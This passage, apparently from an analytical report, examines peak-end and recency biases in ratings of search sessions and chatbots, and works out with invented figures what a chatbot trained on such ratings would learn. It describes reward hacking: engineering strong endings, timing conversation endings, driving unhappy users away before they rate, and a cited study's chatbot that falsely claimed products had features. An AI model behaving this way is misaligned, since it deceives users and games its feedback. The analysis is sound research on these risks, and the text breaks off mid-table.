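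A simple calculation with invented figures shows how weak. Suppose users pick the plan that works better 60 per cent of the time. A month later, the company asks them which plan was better. Some repeat their original choice, and the rest judge afresh, again with a 60 per cent chance of being right. The table gives the probability that a user's first choice was the better plan.

| Users who just repeat their choice | If the user sticks to the choice | If the user changes his mind |
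|---|---|---|
| None | 69% | 50% |
| Half | 63% | 50% |
| All | 60% | Never happens |

If everyone judges afresh the second time, the two answers are separate pieces of evidence. The first gives odds of 60 to 40, or 1.5, and the second multiplies them by 1.5 again, to 2.25, a probability of 69 per cent. If everyone repeats their first answer, the second adds no evidence and the probability stays at 60 per cent. A company that mistook repeated answers for fresh ones would be too confident that it had trained its assistant to write better plans.

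Changes of mind keep their full value as evidence in this calculation, because only users who reassess their choice can change their minds. They also become rarer as more users merely repeat their choice. If nobody did, 48 users in 100 would change their minds, and if half did, only 24 would. A few regretful users may therefore be stronger evidence about a plan than a much larger number who are still pleased with it.

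The problem is worse if something irrelevant influenced the original choices. Suppose most users picked plan A because its wording was more confident. If their later ratings partly repeat those choices, the confident wording helps A twice, once when users choose and again when they rate it a month later. The company may take the later ratings as confirmation that A worked, though few of its users tried B. A system trained on such ratings could also earn higher ratings by getting users to commit to a plan early.

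The strength of the effect in a real move is uncertain. Mather and colleagues expect emotion and the wish to have chosen well to increase the bias in real decisions, but they also think people remember important decisions in more detail, which leaves less room for error. The man probably remembers the Saturday itself very well, but he has to keep the contents of the two plans apart, and he may have read them only once.

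## Recency and peak effects in ratings of search engines and chatbots

Most of the evidence on memory and ratings comes from studies of cold water, operations, films and holidays. Researchers who build search engines and chatbots also study how people judge long interactions, because they use those judgements to compare systems. Several have found that the last part of a session best predicts its overall rating, as the peak-end rule would lead one to expect. But users often get their answer or give up at the last query or reply, so that part could predict their ratings even if they remembered everything perfectly.

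### The last query of a search

Most research on search engines has scored the results of one query at a time, though harder questions take several. Liu, Mao and colleagues (2019), in *Investigating Cognitive Effects in Session-level Search User Satisfaction*, gave people complex search tasks in a laboratory and analysed their satisfaction with each query and with the whole session. Satisfaction with the session correlated most strongly with satisfaction with the last query.

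They also found something like a peak effect within single queries. The average or maximum usefulness of the pages a person opened was a better sign of satisfaction than the relevance of the top results. But the maximum may matter simply because one very useful page can be all a searcher needs.

Satisfaction with one query also depended on the other queries in the session. For example, a mediocre page of results might feel like a success after three useless ones. A person's rating of the last query partly reflects what came before it, which can make that query's results seem to matter more than they did.

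The larger difficulty is that users often stop searching because their last query succeeded. Chen, Dou and Mao (2024), in *Session-level Normalization and Click-through Data Enhancement for Session-based Evaluation*, point out that a user whose first few queries satisfy her may not need any more. Suppose a man wants to know whether he can eat grapefruit with his medicine. His first three queries return nothing useful, the fourth gives him the answer, and he stops. If he rates the session highly because he got his answer, his rating will match his satisfaction with the fourth query and not with the first three. If a user instead gives up and rates the session low, that rating will also match his satisfaction with the last query.

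Two kinds of user would therefore give the same ratings in most sessions:

| Session | Rating from a user who judges the result | Rating from a user who judges the last turn |
|---|---|---|
| Solved in the last turn | High | High |
| Never solved, ends in failure | Low | Low |
| Solved halfway, ends with an irritating turn | High | Low |
| Never solved, ends with a warm apology | Low | High |

We can distinguish these users only by the sessions in the last two rows. A study that records ratings of ordinary searches will contain mostly the first two kinds of session, so a strong correlation with the last query is weak evidence of a memory effect. The laboratory study by Liu and colleagues has this weakness, because its participants had tasks to complete.

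### Metrics that favour later queries

Search researchers nevertheless built the finding into their metrics, the formulas that score a search engine from its results. Earlier metrics for whole sessions relied on the cascade hypothesis, which holds that users pay less attention to lower-ranked results and later queries, so both should count for less. Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Cascade or Recency*, added a second weight that works in the opposite direction. In simplified form, the score of a session with M queries is

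S = Σ e^(−λ(M − m)) · c^(m − 1) · g(m)

Here g(m) is the quality of the results for query m, c is a number below 1 that reduces the weight of later queries, and λ sets how quickly earlier queries lose influence on the final judgement. With c = 0.8 and λ = 0.5 (invented values), the weights for a four-query session are:

| | Query 1 | Query 2 | Query 3 | Query 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cascade weight only | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.51 |
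| With recency weight | 0.22 | 0.29 | 0.39 | 0.51 |

With both weights, each query counts about 1.3 times as much as the one before. Zhang and colleagues found that metrics of this kind matched users' satisfaction better than older metrics did. The strength of both effects varied greatly with the difficulty and complexity of the task. Memory could explain this variation, since a complex search is harder to remember, but so could users' concern with results, since a hard search is less certain to succeed.

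Chen and colleagues later tested several metrics on 994 sessions from a Chinese field study, in which users made 3.4 queries on average and rated each session as a whole. Treating a click as a sign that a result was relevant, they calculated how well each metric's ranking of the sessions matched the users' ranking:

| Metric | Rank correlation with satisfaction |
|---|---|
| Cascade weights, summed over queries | 0.05 |
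| The same sum divided by the number of queries | 0.32 |
| Cascade and recency weights | 0.35 |
| Comparison of the whole session with an ideal one | 0.36 |

Adding recency weights to the sum raises the correlation from 0.05 to 0.35, but only about 0.03 of that gain could reflect extra weight on later queries. Dividing the sum by the number of queries achieves the rest without any recency weighting. The plain sum does badly because it tends to rise with every extra query, and long searches are often frustrating. Recency weights help partly because they stop the score from growing in this way.

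The metric in the last row, which Chen and colleagues designed, gives *less* credit to useful pages that come later. It compares the session with an ideal one in which every relevant page came first, and it counts the time a user spends rewriting a query as wasted. It matched satisfaction slightly better than the recency metric did, so a recency effect isn't needed to explain these ratings.

Removing the metric's penalty for rewriting queries lowered its correlation from 0.36 to 0.33. The drop could mean that users are less satisfied when a search takes more steps, which would count against duration neglect. But users who rewrite a query have usually not yet found what they want, so the drop could also reflect how well the search is going.

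Chen and colleagues also found a drawback to recency weighting. They compared pairs of result lists that two metrics ranked in opposite orders, and checked which metric agreed with a simple measure, the average precision of the results. The metric with cascade weights alone agreed in 84 per cent of the 125,116 pairs, and the one with recency weights in 69 per cent. (The figures add up to more than 100 because a tie in average precision counts as agreement with both.) Recency weighting therefore improved the metric's predictions of what users said but made it a worse guide to the quality of the results, at least as measured by average precision.

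### Conversations with nothing to solve

Conversations without a task avoid the problem of success coming in the last turn. In *Human Evaluation of Conversations is an Open Problem*, Smith, Hsu and colleagues (2022) asked paid online workers to chat with four chatbots while playing an assigned character. Three were versions of BlenderBot, a chatbot from Facebook, and the fourth was a model trained on Reddit posts with no further training on conversation. Each chat ended after the worker and the chatbot had each spoken six times.

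The workers marked each reply as engaging or not, human-like or not, and interesting or not. At the end, they rated the chatbot on the same three qualities from 1 to 5. Smith and colleagues collected about 68 of these final ratings per chatbot, or roughly 270 in all, and fitted the equation

F = a + b₁t₁ + b₂t₂ + … + b₆t₆

where F is the final rating and t₁ to t₆ are the ratings of the six replies, each averaged over the three qualities. If workers simply averaged their impressions of the replies, all six coefficients would be about equal. Instead, later replies tended to have larger coefficients, which Smith and colleagues call a possible recency bias. They suggest that workers may have remembered the latest replies more strongly.

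The workers had no task to solve, so success or failure at one can't explain this pattern. But later replies may be better evidence of a chatbot's quality. The first few lines of these chats were mostly greetings, which Smith and colleagues note are harder to judge. In a separate test, workers chose between replies from two chatbots at every turn, and the better chatbot's advantage was usually smaller in the first turn or two.

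The ratings of single replies show the same pattern. Workers found the first reply engaging in 67 per cent of chats with both the best BlenderBot and the Reddit model. By the sixth reply, the figure was 70 per cent for BlenderBot and 46 per cent for the Reddit model. Their final ratings for engagingness were 4.19 and 3.30. When all the chats are pooled in one regression, later replies will predict the final rating better because the two chatbots differ in their later replies. Workers who remembered every reply perfectly and weighted them all equally could produce much the same coefficients.

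Faults such as repetition and contradiction also appear only after several turns. If a worker marks the sixth reply as dull because it repeats the third, the sixth reply's coefficient partly reflects the conversation's earlier quality, just as satisfaction with a last search query does.

The workers also had only six short replies to remember and had just judged each one, so the result may reflect how people combine impressions, as in the experiments with printed discomfort scores, more than what they forget. The chatbots were also much weaker than current assistants, which rarely lose track of the conversation after three turns. The differences between turns that made later replies informative in 2022 may be much smaller now.

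### Happiness after a conversation with GPT-4

In a more recent experiment, Heffner, Qin and colleagues (2025, *Increasing happiness through conversations with artificial intelligence*) had 334 American adults each hold three conversations of four to six minutes with a chatbot running on a stronger model, GPT-4. The topics ranged from gratitude to depression and hurt feelings. After each conversation, participants answered "How happy are you right now?" on a scale from 0 to 100. Another 193 people wrote journal entries on the same topics. The chatbot users were happier afterwards than the journal writers, particularly when the topic was sad.

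Heffner and colleagues explain the ratings by how much better or worse each message was than expected. A separate copy of GPT-4 scored the emotional tone of every message a participant wrote, from 0 (very negative) to 10 (very positive). For the first message, the expected tone was neutral, a score of 5. For later ones, it was the tone of the first message. The difference between actual and expected tone is the prediction error, and the model estimates how much happiness depends on the errors in the first, middle and last messages:

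H = a + 2.20(s₁ − 5) + 0.55(s_mid − s₁) + 0.97(s_last − s₁)

Here s₁ and s_last are the tones of the first and last messages, and s_mid is the average tone of those in between. The first error has the largest weight, followed by the last, and the weight for the middle is just short of statistical significance. Heffner and colleagues take this as evidence of both primacy (extra influence for the beginning) and recency.

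The large first weight is partly a result of how the equation defines an error, because s₁ appears in all three terms. Collecting the terms gives

H = constant + 0.68s₁ + 0.55s_mid + 0.97s_last

If two people's first messages differed by one point in tone and their later messages had the same tone, their predicted happiness would therefore differ by 0.68 points, not 2.20. In this form of the equation, the last message has the largest weight, and the first has a weight close to that of the middle message. The original weights have standard errors of about 0.3, so the order of these three is uncertain. The equation fits a mild recency effect at least as well as a strong primacy effect.

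This is still not evidence of distorted memory. There was no task whose success could explain the result, but participants reported their present mood and did not judge the conversation. They wrote their last message shortly before the question, so it should predict the answer well even if memory plays no part. For ratings, the more interesting result is that tone tended to become more positive during the sad conversations. The chatbot stayed more positive than its user, and the user's messages moved towards its tone. A person who had such a conversation would finish it in a better mood than she was in for most of it, and a session rating collected then might reflect that final mood.

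The conversations took place in December 2023 and January 2024. The instructions also told GPT-4 to be empathic and therapeutic, so the results may not apply to an assistant used for tasks like fixing a spreadsheet.

### Changing only the last pages of an app

*The Peak–End Rule and Retrospective Emotional Valence in Digital Learning Tasks* (Xie and Li, 2026) separated the ending from success at the task by letting everyone finish the same task in MaiMemo, a Chinese vocabulary-learning app, and changing what they saw afterwards. The app has no chatbot, but the experiment comes closest to isolating the ending of an interactive session.

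In their first study, 32 students learned either four or eight English words, saw a page saying that they had finished, and then checked in for the day on a last page. The experimenter immediately replayed a recording of the screen, and the students rated how pleasant each page had been, then the whole experience. The average rating of the peak and end pages correlated at 0.76 with the overall rating, compared with 0.31 for the average of all pages. In the meta-analysis of the peak-end rule, the two predicted overall ratings about equally well. But the students in this study rated the pages from a replay, just before giving the overall rating, rather than in the moment. The page that most often got the highest rating was the one announcing that they had finished, so the peak may have been the pleasure of succeeding.

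The students who learned eight words took nearly twice as long (115 seconds compared with 61) and rated the experience 6.69 out of 9, compared with 7.00. The difference in ratings could easily be chance, but with 16 students in each group, the study can't rule out a fairly large effect of length either. Xie and Li call the result preliminary evidence of duration neglect, partly because the longer task also involved more work.

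The second study randomly assigned 56 other students to four groups, all of whom learned eight words. Xie and Li redesigned the completion page for one group, the check-in page for another, both pages for a third and neither for the fourth. The new versions had brighter colours and cartoon characters. Students rated the whole experience from −4 to +4:

| | Plain check-in page | Redesigned check-in page |
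|---|---|---|
| Plain completion page | 1.60 | 2.69 |
| Redesigned completion page | 2.60 | 2.87 |

Students learned the words before they saw either page, so the task itself can't explain the difference. Students who saw both new pages recalled more words in a test afterwards, 96 per cent compared with 88, but that gap is about two-thirds of a word per student. The cartoon probably couldn't have improved learning that had already taken place, though it might have made students try harder in the test.

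The study also allows a rough comparison of the peak-end rule with a plain average. By Xie and Li's counts, the eight-word task had 19 pages. The new check-in page was rated 1.14 points higher than the old one, which would raise an average of 19 pages by only 0.06. The peak-end rule with equal weights would raise the overall rating by half of 1.14, or 0.57. The actual increase, averaged over the two versions of the completion page, was 0.68. For the completion page, an average would predict an increase of 0.07, and the peak-end rule would predict 0.64 if that page was everyone's peak. The actual increase was 0.60.

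The match is close, but the peak-end formula predicts that the gains from the two new pages should add up, and they did not. Either page alone raised the overall rating by at least one point, while adding the second raised it by no more than 0.3. Students may have treated the completion and check-in pages as a single ending that needed only one pleasant page, because one follows the other. They may also have liked the new design and rated the whole app by it, which would be a judgement about the app's appearance rather than an error of memory.

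Even so, this is the best evidence here that the way an on-screen session ends can change its rating when the work before the ending is the same. The study had only 14 students per group and a task of about two minutes. Its congratulatory pages had no other purpose, whereas an assistant's closing message usually also contains the answer.

### Moving a breakdown from early to late

The corresponding test for a chatbot is to cause the same breakdown at different points in a session. Breakdowns suit this test because they are easy to produce on purpose, for example by having the assistant misread a question. But if a late breakdown leaves the problem unsolved while an early one leaves time to recover, the experiment again confounds timing with success.

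One solution is to give users ten unrelated questions and have the assistant fail on exactly one, so that everyone gets nine answers. Suppose a good answer feels like +2 on a scale from −5 to +5 and the failure like −3. The table shows the ratings that three ways of judging would predict. The recency column gives each score 1.3 times the weight of the one before.

| Question on which the assistant fails | Plain average | Peak-end (peak −3, equal weights) | Recency weights |
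|---|---|---|---|
| Second | 1.5 | −0.5 | 1.8 |
| Ninth | 1.5 | −0.5 | 1.0 |
| Tenth | 1.5 | −3.0 | 0.8 |

The design separates all three models because each predicts a different effect of timing. The average predicts no effect, the peak-end rule predicts an effect only when the last answer fails, and recency weights predict that ratings decline gradually as the failure comes later. A second group could rate each answer as it arrives, to check whether an early failure makes people judge later answers more harshly, as the search studies suggest it might.

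No published experiment seems to have done this with a current assistant. There also appears to be no public dataset from 2025 or 2026 that combines users' ratings of individual turns and whole sessions with a large language model with a record of whether the task succeeded. Without that record, even a very large set of ratings would not solve the grapefruit problem. Companies that ask for ratings of whole sessions could probably assemble this data from their own logs, at least for tasks such as programming, where a test can check the result.

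Recency and peak effects will be harder to study in longer tasks. A programming assistant may now work for an hour and show its user little except a final summary. If she rates the session by that summary, she hasn't forgotten the earlier work, because she never saw it. To test for memory effects in such sessions, researchers would need to compare users who watched the work with users who saw only the end.

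## What a system trained on distorted ratings would learn

Researchers have measured how people rate sessions far more often than they have studied what a system learns from those ratings. Part of what it learns can be calculated, because training makes a system better at whatever its ratings measure. This section therefore relies on analysis, and its numbers are invented except where they come from a cited source.

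### Adding up the steps

Reinforcement learning researchers call a whole session a trajectory, meaning the series of situations a system met and the action it took in each. In a chat, the situation is the conversation so far and the action is the next reply. Early, Bewley and colleagues (2022), in *Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning*, write the usual assumption about a trajectory's value as

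G = R(s₁, a₁) + R(s₂, a₂) + … + R(s_T, a_T)

Here G is the value a person gives the whole session, s and a are the situation and action at each step, and R is the reward for a single step. The person judges each step on its own and gives all steps equal weight. G is then Edgeworth's area under the curve, with turns in place of minutes.

Efroni, Merlis and Mannor (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning with Trajectory Feedback*, assume that a session's score is the sum of its step rewards. Their algorithms receive one score per session and estimate the step rewards whose sums come closest to the scores.

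Learning takes much less data if we assume that a session's value is the sum of its turns' values. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback without Reward Inference* (2024) treats a session's value as a general function of everything in it, with the sum as a special case. Without some restriction on that function, finding the best policy can take on the order of A^H samples, for A possible actions and H steps. With ten possible replies at each of six turns, that is a million. If each reply added a fixed amount at each turn, there would be only sixty amounts to learn.

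The assumption requires people to perform "an accurate unweighted sum" over the steps, as Bewley and Lecue (2022) point out in *Interpretable Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Tree-Structured Reward Functions*. They keep it because it is simple and mathematically convenient, not because psychological evidence supports it. Both they and Early and colleagues name the peak-end rule as a reason it may fail. Bewley and Lecue think it may be a more basic problem that people also judge what a system nearly did or seems about to do, neither of which appears among the steps.

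The effect of peak-end ratings on training depends on the kind of reward model. Suppose the model scores each turn separately, without regard to its position, and predicts the session rating as the average of the turn scores. If a session has six turns that each feel like 6 out of 10, the user rates it 6. Now suppose the chatbot adds a warm summary to the last turn, which then feels like 8. The true average rises only to 6.33, but the peak and the end are both 8, so the user rates the session 8. To match that rating, the model has to score the summary turn at 18, because (5 × 6 + 18) / 6 = 8. The summary raises the model's score for that turn by twelve points, although it made the turn feel only two points better. A chatbot trained against this model could learn to end every reply with a warm summary, even early in a session.

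*Hindsight PRIORs for Reward Learning from Human Preferences* (2024) describes the general problem that many reward functions can give the preferred sessions higher totals while distributing the reward wrongly within them. Those functions produce worse policies in situations outside the training data.

A reward model can also read the whole conversation and give it one score, with no adding up. *Reinforcement Learning from Multi-level and Episodic Human Feedback* (2025) defines a session's reward as its expected grade, which is each possible grade multiplied by the probability that a rater gives it. If half of all raters would give a session 3 and the other half 4, its reward is 3.5. A model that predicts such grades well will also predict the effect of peaks and endings on them. It assigns credit better than a model that adds up turns, but it trains the chatbot to maximise remembered utility.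 (A reward model that represents the rater's memory explicitly might separate the two.)

A learning algorithm may overweight peaks even when the ratings are accurate. Some algorithms keep a trace, a fading record of recent steps, and divide each reward among those steps. *Trace-Mediated Peak Bias* (2026) reports that deep reinforcement learning systems of this kind overvalue peaks unless the optimizer, the procedure that adjusts the network, rescales its adjustments by how much they vary. The paper also claims that the human peak-end rule emerges from the same mechanism, but experiments on artificial networks can't establish how people remember experiences. This bias in learning algorithms is probably small for chatbots, because developers normally train language models with optimizers that do this rescaling.

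### Distortions that cancel

Write a rating as Q + d, where Q is the quality of the session as lived and d is the distortion. If d is the same for every session, it drops out of any comparison:

(Q_A + d) − (Q_B + d) = Q_A − Q_B

The bonus d, which every session receives, has no effect on a reward model trained on comparisons, because the Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between two scores. Training directly on the scores gives the same result on average, because a reply becomes more likely when it scores better than the alternatives, and d raises every score equally.

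A distortion can therefore steer training only if its size depends on something the system controls. Suppose users give an extra half point on sunny days. This adds noise, so developers need more ratings, but the chatbot can't change the weather. If users instead give an extra half point when the last message thanks them, the chatbot controls the bonus, and training will make thanks more common.

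The bonus has to be the same for every session, not just for every turn. If a reward model adds up the scores for each turn, an extra point per turn may let the system raise its total by prolonging the session. Adding up star ratings that start at 1 favours longer sessions for the same reason.

### Six turns under two policies

The peak-end rule is a distortion that can steer training, because a system can affect both its best turn and its last. Suppose two policies handle the same six-turn task, and the user would rate each turn from 0 to 10, with 5 as neutral.

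| | Turns 1 to 5 | Turn 6 | Average | Peak-end value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A | 7 each | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Policy B | 4 each | 9 | 4.83 | 9 |

Policy B's peak is the 9, because it is four points from neutral and the 4s are only one point away. Measured from neutral, A's session totals +12 and B's totals −1, so B's six turns together are slightly worse than six neutral ones.

If users give peak-end a weight of w and the plain average the rest, policy A always gets 7. Policy B gets

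9w + 4.83(1 − w) = 4.83 + 4.17w

which passes 7 once w exceeds 0.52. If a reward model uses these ratings as its scores, the Bradley-Terry formula gives the share of raters who would prefer B:

| Weight on peak-end (w) | Rating of A | Rating of B | Share preferring B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 | 4.8 | 10% |
| 0.25 | 7 | 5.9 | 25% |
| 0.5 | 7 | 6.9 | 48% |
| 0.75 | 7 | 8.0 | 72% |
| 1 | 7 | 9.0 | 88% |

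Training can turn a narrow lead into a near-certain choice. With the usual penalty for drifting from the starting policy, the optimal policy multiplies the starting odds of B over A by e^(lead/β), where β is the strength of the penalty. At w = 0.6, B leads by a third of a point, so if β is 0.1, even odds become about 28 to 1.

No one seems to have measured w for chatbot sessions, and the studies of films, pain and photographs disagree too much to supply a value. Even knowing that w was below 0.52 wouldn't be enough, because that threshold applies only to this pair of policies. Suppose policy C scores 7, 7, 4, 7, 7 and 9. Neglecting one middle turn and improving the last lowers the average only from 7 to 6.83 but raises the peak-end value to 9, so C is rated higher than A once w exceeds 0.08. In general the threshold is a/(a + p), where a is the loss in the average and p is the gain in the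 peak-end value. A w too small to make a system ruin five turns for the sake of the sixth can therefore still lead it to make smaller sacrifices.

The incentive to make these sacrifices grows with session length. In a session of n turns, one more point of quality on an ordinary turn raises the rating by (1 − w)/n. The same point on a last turn that is also the peak raises it by w + (1 − w)/n. With w = 0.2, a point on that last turn raises the rating 2.5 times as much as a point on an ordinary turn in a six-turn session, and 11 times as much in a forty-turn session.

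None of this rewards a system for making the early turns bad. A policy that scores five 7s and then a 9 has a better average than either A or B, and its peak-end value equals B's. Training would favor B over this policy only if good early turns used more of some resource, such as computing time, or if poor early turns made the ending feel better. If neither is true, the danger is that training won't push the system to improve the early turns, because at w = 1, raising the first five from 4 to 7 adds nothing to the reward.

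### What the other distortions reward

Duration neglect removes the penalty for taking up the user's time. That alone doesn't reward long sessions, but they can earn higher ratings if users also judge a session largely by its best moment. If each reply has a one in ten chance of being outstanding, a ten-turn session has a 65 per cent chance of containing at least one outstanding reply, and a forty-turn session has a 99 per cent chance. More turns also bring more chances of a memorable failure, so the incentive to prolong sessions exists only when the failures are milder than the successes. A chatbot might also learn to ask several extra rounds of questions to get a slightly better final answer, since the user's rating reflects the better answer and not the extra rounds.

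When users rate an assistant after a month, forgetting favours many small failures over one large one. Suppose they remember only faults that felt like −2 or worse. One assistant makes twelve mistakes at −1 each, for a total of −12, and another makes a single mistake at −5. The first was worse for users, but they remember none of its mistakes and rate it higher, so training on these ratings would reinforce its behaviour. Such training would also favour a system that replaces one obvious failure with several minor ones, for example by giving an answer that is wrong in small details instead of openly failing.

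The user's general opinion of the product also influences delayed ratings, but it is mostly the same whichever reply the chatbot gave, so it tends to cancel out when replies are compared. Because memory of the session itself fades, training requires more ratings. When the gap between a good and a bad session shrinks from four points to one, as in the earlier example, a developer needs about sixteen times as many ratings to detect it. If the random scatter stays the same, the number required grows with the square of the factor by which the gap shrinks.

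Choice-supportive bias would reward a chatbot for getting users to choose. A chatbot can present one plan for a house move alone, or offer it beside a weaker one and ask which the user prefers. If choosing a plan makes users like it slightly more, the same plan gets a higher rating when the user has picked it. This advantage disappears if every session ends in a choice, but the chatbot often decides whether to offer one. The gain from each choice is probably small.

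People who design services already recommend some of these tactics. *Optimal Structure of Experiential Services* (Roels, 2019), a review of how to structure experiences such as concerts and museum tours, lists five principles that Richard Chase and Sriram Dasu published in 2001, including "Finish strong" and "Build commitment through choice".

### When the user decides which turn is last

A concert has a programme, but a chat ends when the user stops typing. Suppose every turn has the same chance h of being the last, whatever the chatbot wrote. The session reaches turn t with probability (1 − h)^(t−1) and ends there with h times that probability. Therefore

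expected quality of the last turn = h × expected total quality of the session

If each turn has a one-in-six chance of being the last (h = 1/6), sessions last six turns on average, and the expected quality of the last turn is exactly one sixth of the expected total. A policy that improves one improves the other in the same proportion. Because an unpredictable ending is a fair sample of the session, ratings that depended entirely on the ending would train the chatbot for total experienced utility.

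So a system can engineer endings only to the extent that it can predict or influence when they happen. Endings are often easy to predict. A user who writes "great, that's everything" has nearly finished, and so has one whose program has just passed its last test. A chatbot could save its most careful and friendly writing for those moments. When it can't predict the ending, it might treat every reply as a possible last one and close each with a recap and a compliment.

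A chatbot that influences when a conversation ends can raise its ratings without improving any reply. Suppose each reply feels like a 4 or a 9 with equal probability, for an average of 6.5. Users who stop at random moments finish on 6.5 on average. If the chatbot keeps the conversation going after every 4 and ends it after the first 9, they always finish on 9. Sessions then average two turns and 13 points in total, which is still 6.5 per turn. To do this, the chatbot only has to ask another question after a weak reply and say "you're all set" after a strong one.

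Users can also leave early, which works against policy B. Suppose a tenth of the remaining users leave after each of B's five poor turns, so that 59 per cent reach the good ending. If those who leave also give a rating, their peak and end are both 4, and B's average rating under the pure peak-end rule is 0.59 × 9 + 0.41 × 4, or 6.95, just below A's 7. If those who leave never see the rating box, the company collects only 9s and B appears much better than A. A policy can therefore improve its ratings by driving dissatisfied users away before they are asked to rate.

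### Designing an experience for memory

Operations researchers have studied the similar problem of how to arrange a service so that customers are most satisfied afterwards. Das Gupta, Karmarkar and Roels (2016), in *The Design of Experiential Services with Acclimation and Memory Decay*, assume that customers forget earlier moments and also get used to a level of service, so that it pleases them less (acclimation). Forgetting favours putting the best service near the end, while acclimation favours a steep improvement. For short experiences, they recommend a steady rise in the level of service, with most of the time going to the best activities. For long ones, they recommend a U shape, with most of the time going to the worst activities so that the climb at the end is steep.

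The model in the 2019 chapter by Roels is simple enough to show where the U shape comes from. Leaving out satiation and assuming that feelings rise in proportion to service, the remembered value of T periods is

S = Σ δ^(T−t) (x_t − r_t), with r_{t+1} = αx_t + (1 − α)r_t

Here x is the level of service, r is the level the customer is used to, δ is how much each period keeps of its weight as another passes, and α is how fast the customer adjusts. Good service in one period adds to S at that point but raises the standard for every later period. Collecting the terms gives the net effect on S of one more point of service in each of five periods:

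| | Period 1 | Period 2 | Period 3 | Period 4 | Period 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong effects (δ = 0.5, α = 0.9) | −0.08 | −0.15 | −0.29 | −0.40 | 1.00 |
| Mild effects (δ = 0.8, α = 0.3) | −0.10 | 0.01 | 0.19 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

With the strong values, which Roels uses in an illustration, better service in the fourth period lowers the remembered value because it makes the fifth a smaller improvement. A designer arranging activities of quality 1 to 5 should schedule them in the order 4, 3, 2, 1, 5. A designer free to choose any activities would fill the first four periods with the worst available and the last with the best, which is policy B. With the mild values, improving any period except the first raises the remembered value, and a steady rise is best.

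Li, Dai and Qi (2021), in *A Theory of Interior Peaks*, prove a general version of this result. When an experience is long enough, the best selection combines the highest-quality and lowest-quality activities and skips the middling ones. Das Gupta, in *The Design of Experiential Service Processes*, finds that a provider who can set each activity's quality within a range should give later activities higher quality than earlier ones. Dividing a limited amount of computing across a chatbot session is much the same problem.

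In Roels's model, the distortion comes from forgetting, which alone makes remembered value differ from lived value. Acclimation changes how service feels at the time, so a rise in quality may give real pleasure. If customers forget nothing (δ = 1) and adjust completely after each period (α = 1), the remembered and lived values both equal the last level of service minus the starting standard. The ratings of 4, 7 and 9 in the six-turn example are already feelings, so they include any acclimation. For B to win through forgetting alone, the forgetting would have to be severe, with each turn counting only about 0.4 times as much as the next. With the weights from the search metrics, where each query counts 1.3 times as much as the one before, B's weighted average is 5.5 and A wins easily.

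The best moment sometimes belongs in the middle. Michael Jackson sang "Billie Jean" second of five songs at the 1993 Super Bowl, and Li, Dai and Qi explain such programmes by assuming that people forget the peak more slowly than the rest. They tested three activities across many combinations of forgetting and acclimation rates. When the activities were worth 0.1, 2.9 and 3.0, putting the best one in the middle was optimal in at least 88 per cent of combinations. When they were worth 1.5, 1.5 and 3.0, it was optimal in at most about 5 per cent. If the peak is in the middle, a low point should come just before or after it, for contrast. A developer who checked a chatbot only for suspiciously good endings could miss a peak placed in the middle.

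Roels calls the peak-end rule "deceptive for design" because it implies that the same activities are equally satisfying in any order, as long as the last one stays the same. If a system were trained on ratings that followed this rule exactly, most of what happened in a session would depend on other signals or chance.

Service designers usually assume a captive customer who stays to the end, as in a concert or a dental procedure, and they plan the programme in advance. Chatbot developers can do neither, but they have plenty of data and quick results. Roels (2025) argues in *Optimizing Service Encounters* that these conditions make this a good time to optimize services. With enough ratings, a training process could arrive at a U shape without anyone intending it.

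### Conditions under which the argument fails

Training on session ratings would not produce engineered endings under every circumstance. The argument fails, or loses most of its force, in the following cases:

- **Raters don't rely on memory.** In their experiments with people, Bewley and Lecue showed pairs of short videos side by side, looped them and set no time limit, which they expected to reduce the peak-end effect only partly. Comparisons of single chatbot replies on a screen leave even less to remember.
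- **Good endings and good sessions go together.** Training can reinforce only what a system already does some of the time. If the versions that finish well also do well earlier, choosing by the ending picks the right ones.
- **The system can't predict or influence the last turn.** The ending is then a fair sample of the session, as long as users who leave early still count. The peak could still distort the ratings.
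- **Every session gets the same ending.** If the company adds an identical closing message to every chat, its effect on the ratings is roughly constant and mostly cancels.
- **Other signals outweigh the rating.** Policy B leads A by at most two points. If a program checks the work and a pass adds three, B's ending can't make up for a failure that A avoids.
- **Training pressure is weak.** With a lead of a third of a point and β = 2 instead of 0.1, even odds move only to about 1.2 to 1.
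- **The last turn delivers what the user came for.** If it contains the working formula, a higher rating may be an accurate report of its value.

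## Evidence from systems trained or designed on user feedback

The evidence covers only parts of the argument that training on session ratings would produce engineered endings. Experiments with shopping advisers and other chatbots have shown that training on user approval can raise ratings while users get worse help. Separate research on companion apps shows that some chatbots interfere with goodbyes. No study seems to have linked the two by training a chatbot on ratings of whole sessions and then examining how it ends them.

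### Rating a purchase before and after the outcome

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, trained small chatbots to advise people on what to buy, where to eat and which online course to take. In the shopping task, the user needs a product with a particular feature, such as a television with 8K resolution, and can buy one of three products or none. Only the chatbot can see a table of the products' features, so the user has to ask about them before deciding.

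The researchers scored each decision by what they called true utility. Buying nothing scores 0, and buying a product without the required feature scores −1. Buying a suitable product scores the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price paid, so paying $400 for a suitable television when another was available for $300 scores 0.75.

A larger language model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the users and supplied the feedback, with 10,000 training comparisons for each task. In one condition, it judged the chatbot's service immediately after the decision. In the other, it first saw a simulated outcome, such as whether the television had 8K resolution. With immediate feedback, satisfaction rose throughout training while true utility fell below zero. The chatbot learned to claim that televisions had 8K resolution when none did. With feedback after the outcome, satisfaction and true utility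 rose together.

An immediate rating depends partly on a prediction, which the chatbot can influence. Suppose a suitable television is worth +1 to a buyer and an unsuitable one −1. If she thinks there is a one in three chance that a certain model is suitable, she expects a value of −0.33. If the chatbot falsely assures her that it is suitable, and her estimate rises to 90 per cent, she expects 0.8, though the television is the same. Once she knows the outcome, the false assurance no longer raises her rating. Liang and colleagues point out that simulated outcomes can remove the incentive to mislead even if they are inaccurate, as long as the chatbot's reply can't affect them.

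They then tested two trained versions of Llama-3-8B on 200 people, using ten shopping scenarios. Participants chose which questions to ask, received answers that the chatbot had generated beforehand, made a decision and rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product met their requirement. Participants gave a second rating, and buyers said whether they would keep or return the product.

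| | Chatbot trained on immediate feedback | Chatbot trained on feedback after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
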